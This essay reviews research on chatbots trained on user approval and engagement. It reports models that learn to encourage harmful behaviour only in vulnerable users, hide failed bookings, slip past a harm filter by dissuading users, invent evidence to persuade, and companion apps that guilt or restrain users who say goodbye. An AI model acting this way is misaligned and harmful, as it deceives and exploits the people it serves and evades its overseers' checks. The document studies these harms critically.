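Because it is unlikely that everyone would reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction, Williams and colleagues repeated the first setting with a mixed population, in which as few as 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest rewarded good advice. Each user had a short profile, like the notes a chatbot with memory keeps. The vulnerable users' profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

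The model learned to distinguish vulnerable users from the rest, giving most users sensible advice but encouraging the vulnerable ones to do what they were tempted to do. The effect showed little sign of weakening when vulnerable users made up an even smaller share of all users.

Suppose most users rate honest advice 7 out of 10 and harmful encouragement 4, while vulnerable users rate the advice 4 and the encouragement 9.

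| What the model does | Average from the 98% | Average from the 2% | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone honestly | 7 | 4 | 6.94 |
| Encourages everyone | 4 | 9 | 4.10 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable | 7 | 9 | 7.04 |

A model that encouraged everyone would sharply lower the company's ratings, and an A/B test would show the drop. A model that encourages only the vulnerable users gets a higher average rating than either that model or the honest one, so in a test against the honest model it would look like a small improvement. The sensible feedback from the other 98% of users doesn't protect the vulnerable ones, because the model can satisfy both groups by treating them differently.

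Checking conversations at random wouldn't reliably reveal the problem either. If 2% of conversations are harmful, someone who reads 50 of them has a 36% chance of seeing none:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

Standard evaluations are even worse, since they may include no vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The sycophancy tests check, for example, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model on all three tests, and even models trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored about the same.

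A model can learn to target vulnerable users from cues less obvious than gullibility. In a follow-up where half the users were vulnerable, their profiles differed from the others' only in saying they liked red instead of blue, and the model learned to target them even faster. In another version the opening messages were identical, so the model had to infer from the conversation which users were vulnerable. With this weaker cue, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and in 20% of those with other users, who had never rewarded the harmful behavior.

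### Competing for customers, voters and likes

A model can also win approval by beating a rival. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people chose between them, and the model was trained on the winning message. In the variant shown below, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. Its instructions were to stay faithful to the source.

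El and Zou then set each trained model against its original self, so 50% would mean no improvement. They also had GPT-4o look for misleading messages:

| Arena and model | Share of contests won after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
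| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In sales, "misleading" means unfair or deceptive marketing, such as describing a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned the material. In the other two settings, a text counts as misleading if it includes any number that isn't in the source. One post said 80 people died in a bombing, when the article said at least 78. This measure is crude because it counts a correct figure from elsewhere as misleading and misses lies that contain no numbers.

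The best-known result is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. This was for Qwen, whose disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, a serious increase, though most posts still contained no invented figure. Llama's disinformation fell while its posts became more popular. The paper's abstract also reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deception by only 5.7%.

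The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education, location and income instead of by biography, training still made messages more successful and increased deceptive marketing and populist rhetoric, but election disinformation didn't change on average. On this evidence, competing for approval often makes models less honest, but not always, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests.

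*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment that used a more reliable measure and found a larger effect. One model plays a prosecutor in real criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. It has a fixed list of evidence, so invented claims are easier to identify. Another model plays a juror and reports how likely it is to convict. The prosecutor's reward is the change in that probability, which, like approval, depends only on the listener's reaction.

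The smaller of the two main models raised a sceptical juror's probability, which started at 10%, by 49 percentage points before training and 86 points afterwards. Its invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest techniques, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not favour them over invention. The trained models also invented more claims when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't been trained on.

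### Filters and added safety training

Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the model learned from them, regardless of how users had rated them. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every case.

The filter stopped the model from learning to say that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter had access to the tool's error message and was instructed to treat hiding errors from the user as deception, but it still missed much of this behaviour. Users are also less likely to catch it than a false confirmation, which they will discover at the airport. Someone who has been persuaded to stay at home may never suspect anything.

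In the therapy and political settings, the filter detected the blatant cases, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through.

The other remedy was to mix in examples from standard safety datasets. Even when these made up three-quarters of the training data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. But scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, so a company relying on those tests would have thought the remedy was working. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar risk, that training models to be truthful can reward deception that is harder to detect.

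Reading a model's reasoning may not help much either. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to reason in writing before it replied, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation.

Wei and colleagues tried to fix the reward itself. They subtracted 0.3 for each kind of dishonest or coercive tactic that a judge found in a trial:

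reward = change in the juror's belief − 0.3 × number of bad tactics

Suppose a prosecutor raises the probability of conviction from 0.1 to 0.9 by inventing evidence and pressuring the juror. The reward is the gain of 0.8 minus a penalty of 0.6, or 0.2. An honest case that raises the probability only to 0.6 has no penalty, so its reward is higher, at 0.5. However, the penalty counts each kind of tactic once, so inventing six facts is penalized no more than inventing one. That may be part of the reason the penalty reduced coercion more than distortion.

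The penalty cut bad tactics by more than half, but it also left the model much less persuasive than it would have been otherwise. The best approach was to train the model on honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, and then apply the penalty, which reduced bad tactics by 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one. Honest examples alone helped at first, but much of the benefit wore off once the model was again rewarded only for persuading. The same model served as both juror and judge of tactics, so some of the apparent improvement could be bad behaviour that it failed to notice.

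Teaching the prosecutor to recognise invented evidence made it almost perfect at spotting false claims when asked, but it kept using about as many bad tactics as before. A company can't assume that a model will stop making false claims once it can identify them. The company has to train the model so that false claims don't increase its reward, and accept some loss in whatever measure it was trying to raise.

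### Were the simulated users too easy to fool?

The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers created the weakness they then found. They told a language model to play someone who rewards bad advice, and training produced bad advice. El and Zou's audience is also odd because its personas include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Real people might know that a claim is false, or look it up.

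Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their setup are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails, but they say their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users give the kind of feedback used in the setup. People like having their opinions confirmed, and they often rate advice before seeing its consequences. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real people about whether an answer was correct.

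This is good evidence against the claim that it could never happen, but little evidence of how often it would, because simulated users are much more consistent than people. A real person with a gambling problem might reward encouragement on Friday night and resent it on Monday morning. This objection is weakest for the booking setting, where even users who aren't gullible would be pleased to hear that their flight is booked if they can't see the error.

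El and Zou checked one simulated result with people. They showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after, covering 49 products in all. Participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The reported significance is somewhat overstated because it treats all 925 choices as independent, though they came from only 38 people. The check shows that people found the pitches written after training more appealing, but not that deception made them so. El and Zou didn't repeat it for elections or social media.

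Meta has trained versions of its chatbot on signs of users' approval and tested them on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used heart reactions from people talking to Meta AI to train a reward model that predicts which replies will get a heart. They gave this reward varying weight alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, the version with the most weight on hearts got 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score was 16% lower and its safety score also fell. A version with less weight on hearts got 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score was 4% lower.

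When Meta rewarded its model for hearts from users, its replies became more cheerful, and some became strange. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some chats the model said it at every turn. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Chai's reward for longer conversations discourages replies like "good night", which Meta's reward encouraged. Training on approval therefore doesn't necessarily make people stay longer, though in Meta's data people who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to return.

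Han and colleagues didn't look for the targeted harm that Williams and colleagues found, but their data suggest that real feedback is far from a fair sample of users. Only about one message in a thousand got a heart, and hearts were concentrated in areas such as emotional bonding with the AI and personal writing. If vulnerable people react more often than others, a vulnerable 2% of users could supply much more than 2% of the training signal. The risk is smaller if they react less often, and a company with the data could find out which is true.

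### Can models manipulate real people?

The manipulative tactics a model learns matter more if they work on people. Google DeepMind tested this in March 2026 with 10,101 participants in Britain, the US and India. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) asked participants to choose between two fictitious investment funds, take a position on a public policy, or choose between two fictitious health supplements.

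One group then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side using manipulative techniques such as guilt or false urgency. For a second group, the model had a secret side to argue for but instructions not to deceive. A third group read cards that favoured one side. The table shows how many of those who started out on the other side switched, calculated from the published counts and odds ratios:

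| Topic | Told to manipulate | Given only a side to argue | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In finance and policy, talking to the model changed many more minds than reading the cards, but telling the model to manipulate did not significantly change how many people switched. In the policy conversations, manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the model not told to. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less persuasion, and attacks on other groups with more. In health, the model told to manipulate did better than both the other model and the cards.

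The model could therefore sway real people, but much of its effect in finance and policy may have been ordinary persuasion. Unlike a card, a conversation can respond to a person's doubts. Under the autonomy argument, the second group still has grounds for complaint, because the model hid that it was taking a side.

People's actions changed less than their opinions. In finance, 62% of those who talked to the manipulative version were willing to stake a small bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who read cards. Donations to a campaign on the policy issue didn't differ significantly between the groups.

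In DeepMind's experiments, Gemini had instructions to influence people, whereas Williams and colleagues' model learned its tactics from ratings alone. DeepMind's participants also didn't have weeks of history with the chatbot or any particular vulnerability for it to exploit. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the areas still to be tested. At Meta, training on hearts had raised approval the most in companionship, relationship support and role-play.

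## Companion apps that answer a goodbye by holding the user back

A company can only guess when someone scrolling through a feed would rather stop, but many chatbot users signal it by saying goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond to these goodbyes. Five popular apps answered 37% of them with an emotional appeal to stay. In experiments, such appeals kept people talking, though not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers call this a dark pattern, a design that steers users into doing what they did not intend or would not choose on reflection.

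### How often people say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for 60 parting expressions, such as "goodbye" and "ttyl". They found at least one of these in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app. They also found them in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness.

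People said goodbye more often in longer conversations, and in the longest ones the rate passed 50%. An app designed to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye would therefore get most of its chances to do so with its heaviest users.

### The audit of six apps

The researchers then tested Flourish and five of the most downloaded companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai and Chai. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the chatbot and then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times per app, and two of them independently classified the 1,200 replies.

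PolyBuzz tried to hold the user back in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish never did. The overall rate of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the rate to 31%.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
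| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The chatbot narrates grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the conversation | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies used two tactics.

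The setup may have made the most common tactic appear more often than it would in real use. GPT-4o played the user and had instructions to ask follow-up questions, so the user seemed interested. It then left abruptly after four exchanges. "You're leaving already?" is a more natural reply to that exit than to a goodbye after two hours.

Other tactics may become more common as a conversation goes on. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play companions while a simulated user pushed them towards harmful behaviour, including manipulation and control. The share of conversations in which the model behaved harmfully rose from 9.8% with one exchange to 28.1% with seven. Some of that increase is to be expected, since a longer conversation has more replies that can go wrong. Still, 44% of the failures in the longest conversations first appeared after the third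 reply, so an audit that used only short conversations could miss many of them.

### A rough estimate of how many chats are affected

If 11.5% of chats contain a goodbye, and apps answer 37.4% of those with a tactic, the share of all chats affected is:

0.115 × 0.374 ≈ 0.043

That is about 4%. Someone who has three chats a day would run into a tactic about four times a month.

This is only an illustration, because the two figures describe different products. The 11.5% goodbye rate comes from Flourish, the one app that used no tactics. The 37.4% tactic rate is an average across five other apps that ignores how many people use each one. Using Chai's tactic rate instead of the average gives 1.6%, while combining Cleverbot's goodbye rate with PolyBuzz's tactic rate gives nearly 14%. Multiplying the figures also assumes that an app responds to a goodbye the same way after a short chat as after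 a long one, which nobody has checked.

### Do the tactics work?

To test whether the tactics keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. They then sent Jessie a goodbye chosen from a short menu. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. After that, participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

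In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a single goodbye and reply from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the two:

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intent to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
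| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's best-known result, up to 14 times more engagement, compares the 3.60 messages with the 0.23. The ratio is large because hardly anyone answers a neutral farewell. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added about three messages and 80 seconds. Some of that gain comes from the wording, since anyone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to write back.

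The researchers also asked people how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, to see which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity accounted for it after the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not for extra time, which fits people sending a quick objection and leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. Because people rated their feelings afterwards, this is weaker evidence than the message counts.

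A third experiment, which compared the fear-of-missing-out reply with a neutral one among 1,160 people, supports the finding about enjoyment. Curiosity averaged about 68 out of 100 after the fear-of-missing-out reply and 51 after the neutral one, while enjoyment was about 57 after both. The fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it does not seem to need an established relationship.

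In transcripts from a sample of people who kept writing after a tactic, 75% repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. When Jessie grabbed one participant's arm, the participant offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". The autonomy argument applies more clearly here than to an endless feed, because these people had said they were leaving and the reply worked against that decision.

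But the participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and they were paid to be there. Someone who needs to sleep or collect a child might ignore Jessie more readily, or might lose more by staying. The experiments lasted only minutes, so they can't show whether such replies build attachment over weeks. A later trial examined that question more directly.

### Designed, learned or copied from fiction?

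De Freitas and colleagues do not establish where the tactics come from. A company could have written them into the chatbot's standing instructions. Flourish shows that an app can avoid the tactics, but this does not prove that the other five companies chose to use them.

Training could also produce these replies. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though it rewarded longer conversations in training. Chai also trained against replies that users rejected, which may have lowered the rate. The researchers also tested Chai through its programming interface, which may not run the same models as the app. Either way, the result is evidence against the idea that training for longer conversations is enough to produce these replies.

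The chatbots may also be imitating fiction. Narrating an action, such as grabbing someone's arm, is a convention of online role-play, and lovers in stories often beg each other to stay. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots. One woman chose a character on Character.ai without knowing that another user had based it on a mentally ill character in a book. The chatbot became possessive and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened to kill itself. This could have happened without anyone at the company intending it. But Replika, which offers a single companion instead of a cast of characters, held users back slightly more often than Character.ai did, so borrowed characters can't be the whole explanation.

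The rate of harmful behaviour also depends on the underlying model. In tests by Liao and colleagues using the same characters and scenarios, it ranged from 3.8% of conversations for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B. Just by switching to a cheaper model, a company could cause its app to start pressing users to stay when they say goodbye.

Outsiders could settle much of this if they had access. The standing instructions would show whether anyone had asked for the tactics. Sending the same goodbyes to a model before and after engagement training would isolate the effect of training, and comparing a plain character with a melodramatic one on the same model would isolate the effect of fiction. Records of A/B tests would show whether the company knew how clingy goodbyes affected engagement. If it measured that effect and then kept the goodbyes, it chose to use them, regardless of what first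 produced them.

### Closing questions and friendliness in general chatbots

A chatbot can also prolong a conversation before the user says goodbye, by ending each reply with a question. Several people Chen and Hiniker interviewed described this. One man told Grok, xAI's general chatbot, that he felt down, and after talking for a while said he felt better. Grok then asked him to say more about how he felt now, and added that it had all the time in the world for him.

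As with OpenAI's example reply, it can be hard to tell whether such a question is good listening or a way to prolong the chat. *When Chatbots Accommodate* compared how chatbots responded to vulnerable users in about 47,000 turns of real conversation. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, whereas Replika consistently asked questions and stayed present. A grieving person might well prefer Replika's approach.

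Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 models for *DarkBench*, the best-known benchmark for dark patterns in chatbots. They found "user retention" in 77% of the replies to prompts designed to elicit it, with rates from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. This measure has a similar difficulty, because they define user retention as trying to foster a sense of friendship, and the users in their prompts ask for it. In one prompt, a user who has had a rough day and has nobody to talk to says they could "really use a friend right now". A warm reply could count as a dark pattern. The benchmark does not test goodbyes, so the 77% can't be compared with the 37% from the companion apps.

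*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) uses a narrower definition, counting a reply as an "engagement hook" only if it prolongs the conversation, encourages a return visit or fosters dependence beyond what the user asked for. The researchers took their prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, but selected and often rewrote them to provoke bad behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 used a hook in 36% of the cases that tested for one, which isn't its rate in everyday use. The measure is also fragile, because small changes in a prompt's wording reversed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons.

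The results show that companies can change this behaviour quickly. Across the nine kinds of behaviour tested, including flattery and claims to have feelings, Grok 3 broke the rules in 67% of checks, the highest rate of the 26 models. Nineteen months later, Grok 4.7 broke them in 14%, the lowest rate, and it also had the lowest rate of engagement hooks.

Users often miss the milder tactics. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of chatbot replies to 34 adults under the age of 30 and asked whether anything felt manipulative. One reply in each pair contained a dark pattern. Nearly everyone objected to a chatbot that turned sexual with a 14-year-old. Only 19 noticed when a reply was padded to prolong the exchange, and some took the padding for thoroughness. Even fewer people may notice in ordinary use, when no researcher is asking them to look for manipulation.

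When participants recognised a dark pattern, they still preferred that reply in 18% of cases, often because it was comforting or convenient. Knowing choice is a partial defence here, as it is for ChatGPT's selectable personalities, but it doesn't cover the goodbye tactics, because the user has just said they want to leave.

### When the chatbot writes first

Some companion apps message users who have left the app. One woman in the study by Chen and Hiniker was visiting her boyfriend when her companion sent her notifications. In one, it asked why she was with someone else instead of with it, and in another it wrote, "I could be better". A second woman suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, but she still felt that the companion might need her company to feel alive.

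Unprompted messages make engagement figures harder to interpret. Return visits are a useful sign of an app's value only if people decide on reflection to open it, and a message that plays on guilt or jealousy interferes with that decision. If the woman had opened the app to placate her companion, the company would have recorded a return visit like any other.

The benchmarks miss unprompted messages because they test only replies. Huang and colleagues say chatbots should not send surprise messages or push notifications unless an informed adult has asked for them, but their benchmark can't check whether an app complies. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) recommends that companion chatbots for teenagers let conversations end naturally and never express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves.

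### Will competition drive these tactics out?

An optimist might expect the problem to correct itself. People dislike clingy partners, so they should leave clingy apps for better ones, and companies should drop the tactics to keep their customers.

The experiments partly support this. Restraint raised people's stated intent to leave by 28 points, and emotional neglect raised it by 24. Both tactics also made people more likely to say that they would warn others and that the company deserved to be sued. One participant in the first experiment posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit, where others called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive" and compared it to their exes.

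But the fear-of-missing-out reply held people longest and did not raise their intent to leave. Premature exit, the most common tactic in the audit, barely raised it. People still rated both replies as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that compared all five replies in A/B tests would probably drop the one in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm and keep the fear-of-missing-out reply. Fear of missing out and premature exit together made up about half of the manipulative replies in the audit, so even if competition eliminated the other tactics, the apps would still try to hold users back after nearly a fifth of goodbyes.

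These ratings are also a poor guide to what committed users would do. The participants had no history with the fictional app, and even after a neutral farewell their intent to leave was 46 out of 100. A person who has spent a year telling a companion about her life can't take that relationship to a competitor. One of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed had decided to delete her app after her exams, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". The woman whose companion threatened suicide did leave, but only after she had been harmed, and she is now afraid to try another.

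Competition might work better over a longer period. Narayanan's example of extra notifications suggests that people can tire of a tactic they tolerate at first, and they could also tire of a chatbot that keeps prolonging goodbyes. A companion app could test this by giving half its new users plain farewells for a year and comparing how many in each group keep using the app, but no company has published such a test.

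## A four-week trial of chatbots tuned to seek a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial that tested whether people become attached to a chatbot. Over the month, people found a relationship-seeking chatbot less and less engaging, but they became sadder when each week's conversations ended.

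The trial measured liking (the pleasure people take in an experience) separately from wanting (the drive to seek it). The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler, for example, can feel driven to play and no longer enjoy it much.

### Adjusting a model's warmth

The simplest way to make a chatbot friendly is to instruct it in words. But participants could undo that by asking it to act more like a tool, and "fairly friendly" is hard to measure out in equal steps. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. This is a direction added to a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text:

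new activation = original activation + λ × v

Here v is the direction and λ is a multiplier that sets its strength. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the original activation is (0.20, 1.10) and v is (0.60, −0.30), then λ = 0.5 gives (0.50, 0.95) and λ = −0.5 gives (−0.10, 1.25). The rest of the model uses the altered numbers to produce a warmer or colder reply.

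To find v, the researchers generated about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one not. Relationship-seeking replies joke, display emotion, claim to have had experiences, share "personal" details and show interest in the user. The researchers trained v so that adding it made such replies more likely and subtracting it made the opposite kind more likely. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, one of Meta's freely available models, at five settings from −1 to +1. Most of the results compare the two positive settings (the warm models) with the two negative ones (the cold models).

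The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its friendliness. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of multipliers. Some of the results below may therefore be due to agreement and flattery.

### Twenty conversations in a month

In spring 2025, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census by age, gender and race, to talk to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned how warm the model was, whether people discussed personal matters or debated UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. They paid participants £12 an hour, and 1,820 people reached the final session. A separate group of 1,506 had one session and took a follow-up survey about a month later.

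A third of the main group had already used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so the gap closed by 0.36 points each time:

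11 − 19 × 0.36 ≈ 4

Ratings of helpfulness did not differ between warm and cold models at any stage. The table shows the average differences on this and other 100-point scales:

| Rating | Warm minus cold | Personal topics minus politics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | +3.5 |
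| Relying on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

What people talked about affected their reliance on the chatbot more than its personality did. A company could therefore increase reliance by getting people to talk about themselves, without making its chatbot any warmer. Memory made little difference to most outcomes, though people clearly noticed whether the model had it.

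### Growing attachment

The main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over. Warm models raised this by 6 points on average. Sadness increased over the month in every group, and faster with warmer models, while the feeling of being understood declined. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so the measure is a reasonable test of attachment but may exaggerate how steadily attachment grew.

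What people say about their feelings may not match what they do, so Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural test. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. 44% chose to say goodbye, and they reported much more sadness than the rest (66 points against 36).

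Some of the goodbyes were presumably politeness, since people also thank chatbots. But the odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies a rate of about 28% in the single-session group. Participants weren't randomly assigned between those two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive. Goodbye rates did not differ significantly between warm and cold models overall, because the coldest model also drew many goodbyes. Nearly 16% of people who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others.

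The table's row on future companionship shows the clearest sign of lasting demand. A month with a warm model made people more inclined to seek AI companionship, whereas a single session had no significant effect a month later. Carroll and colleagues had shown in simulation that a recommender could gain by changing its users' tastes. In this trial, the version real people were assigned changed what they said they wanted, though nobody had trained the model to do this.

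Kirk and colleagues also fitted a trend to each person's liking and wanting. For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which they treat as a sign that dependency is forming. Compared with cold models, warm models produced one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people. A warm model discussing personal topics, the combination closest to a companion app, produced one additional case for every 11 people compared with a cold model discussing politics.

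"Dependency" is a strong word for this, because the classification uses only the direction of each trend and so includes people whose enjoyment fell very slightly. Wanting rose for 68% of participants, and liking also rose for most of that group.

### No lasting gain in wellbeing

People felt a little better straight after talking to a warm model than after a cold one, but the benefit shrank over the month. Warmth made no difference to scores on questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small average effect.

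The topic of conversation had a slight effect on emotional health. People who discussed personal matters ended the month 0.06 standard deviations below those who discussed politics. The personal group was no worse off than the single-session group, while the political group was about 0.09 better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations took up time people could have spent on something better for them. The political group's result also seems inconsistent with the abstract's statement that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit, although it comes from the non-randomised comparison.

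### The most appealing level of warmth

Of the five warmth settings, 0.5 scored highest for engagement, attachment, seeming like a friend and demand for future companionship. At the warmer setting of 1.0, people liked the model less and were less attached to it. Its replies were still coherent, so its heavy displays of emotion and claims of lived experience probably put people off.

Kirk and colleagues placed existing chatbots on this scale by giving 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and having GPT-4.1 score the replies. Scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a multiplier of 0.28, between the unsteered Llama and the most appealing setting.

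Suppose a company with such a model tests a warmer version at 0.5. Users find it more engaging, so the company releases it. It then tries 1.0, ratings drop, and it returns to 0.5. Attachment is highest at that level, even if nobody at the company measured attachment or wanted to increase it. Users' dislike of excessive warmth limits how warm the model becomes, but not to the level that is best for them.

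Moving from 0.28 to 0.5 would probably bring a modest gain, because the curve is fairly flat near its peak and the differences in the table are between settings much further apart. Other models may have a different peak from Llama's. The trend up to 2025 may not continue, since GPT-5 was colder than the model it replaced and Grok's engagement hooks later became rarer.

A short test would make the warm models look better than they are, because nearly two-thirds of their advantage in engagingness had gone by the twentieth conversation. If the gap kept closing at the same rate, it would disappear after about 11 more conversations, but the trial ended too soon to test this. Chai ranks its models within about three hours, and each of the side-by-side votes OpenAI collected covers a single exchange. Both methods collect people's opinions when warmth improves them most.

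Running the test for longer would only partly correct this. A company that asked people after a month how engaging the chatbot was would see the smaller gap. If it counted return visits instead, the warm version might still get clearly more of them, because demand for companionship had increased. OpenAI tracks return visits because it reasons that people come back to useful things. In this trial, people found warm and cold models equally useful, but the warm ones left them wanting more AI companionship.

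### The OpenAI and MIT studies

Kirk and colleagues assigned everyone roughly the same amount of use. An earlier study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked at people who used ChatGPT in different amounts. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that collected 4,076 responses through a pop-up in November 2024. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day. Power users were slightly more likely than other voice users to call ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not.

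Software also searched more than 3 million conversations for signs such as affection or requests for emotional support, without any person reading them. Even most power users showed any given sign rarely or never. The signs appeared regularly among the top tenth, and in over half of conversations for a few people. This group would barely affect an average across all users.

The two organisations also ran a month-long trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. They recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day; 981 completed the trial. Each participant was given text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice, along with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

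People used the engaging voice longest, at 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, also reported that voice users were slightly less lonely than text users after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment is questionable when the voice changes how long people talk. A revised version reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions.

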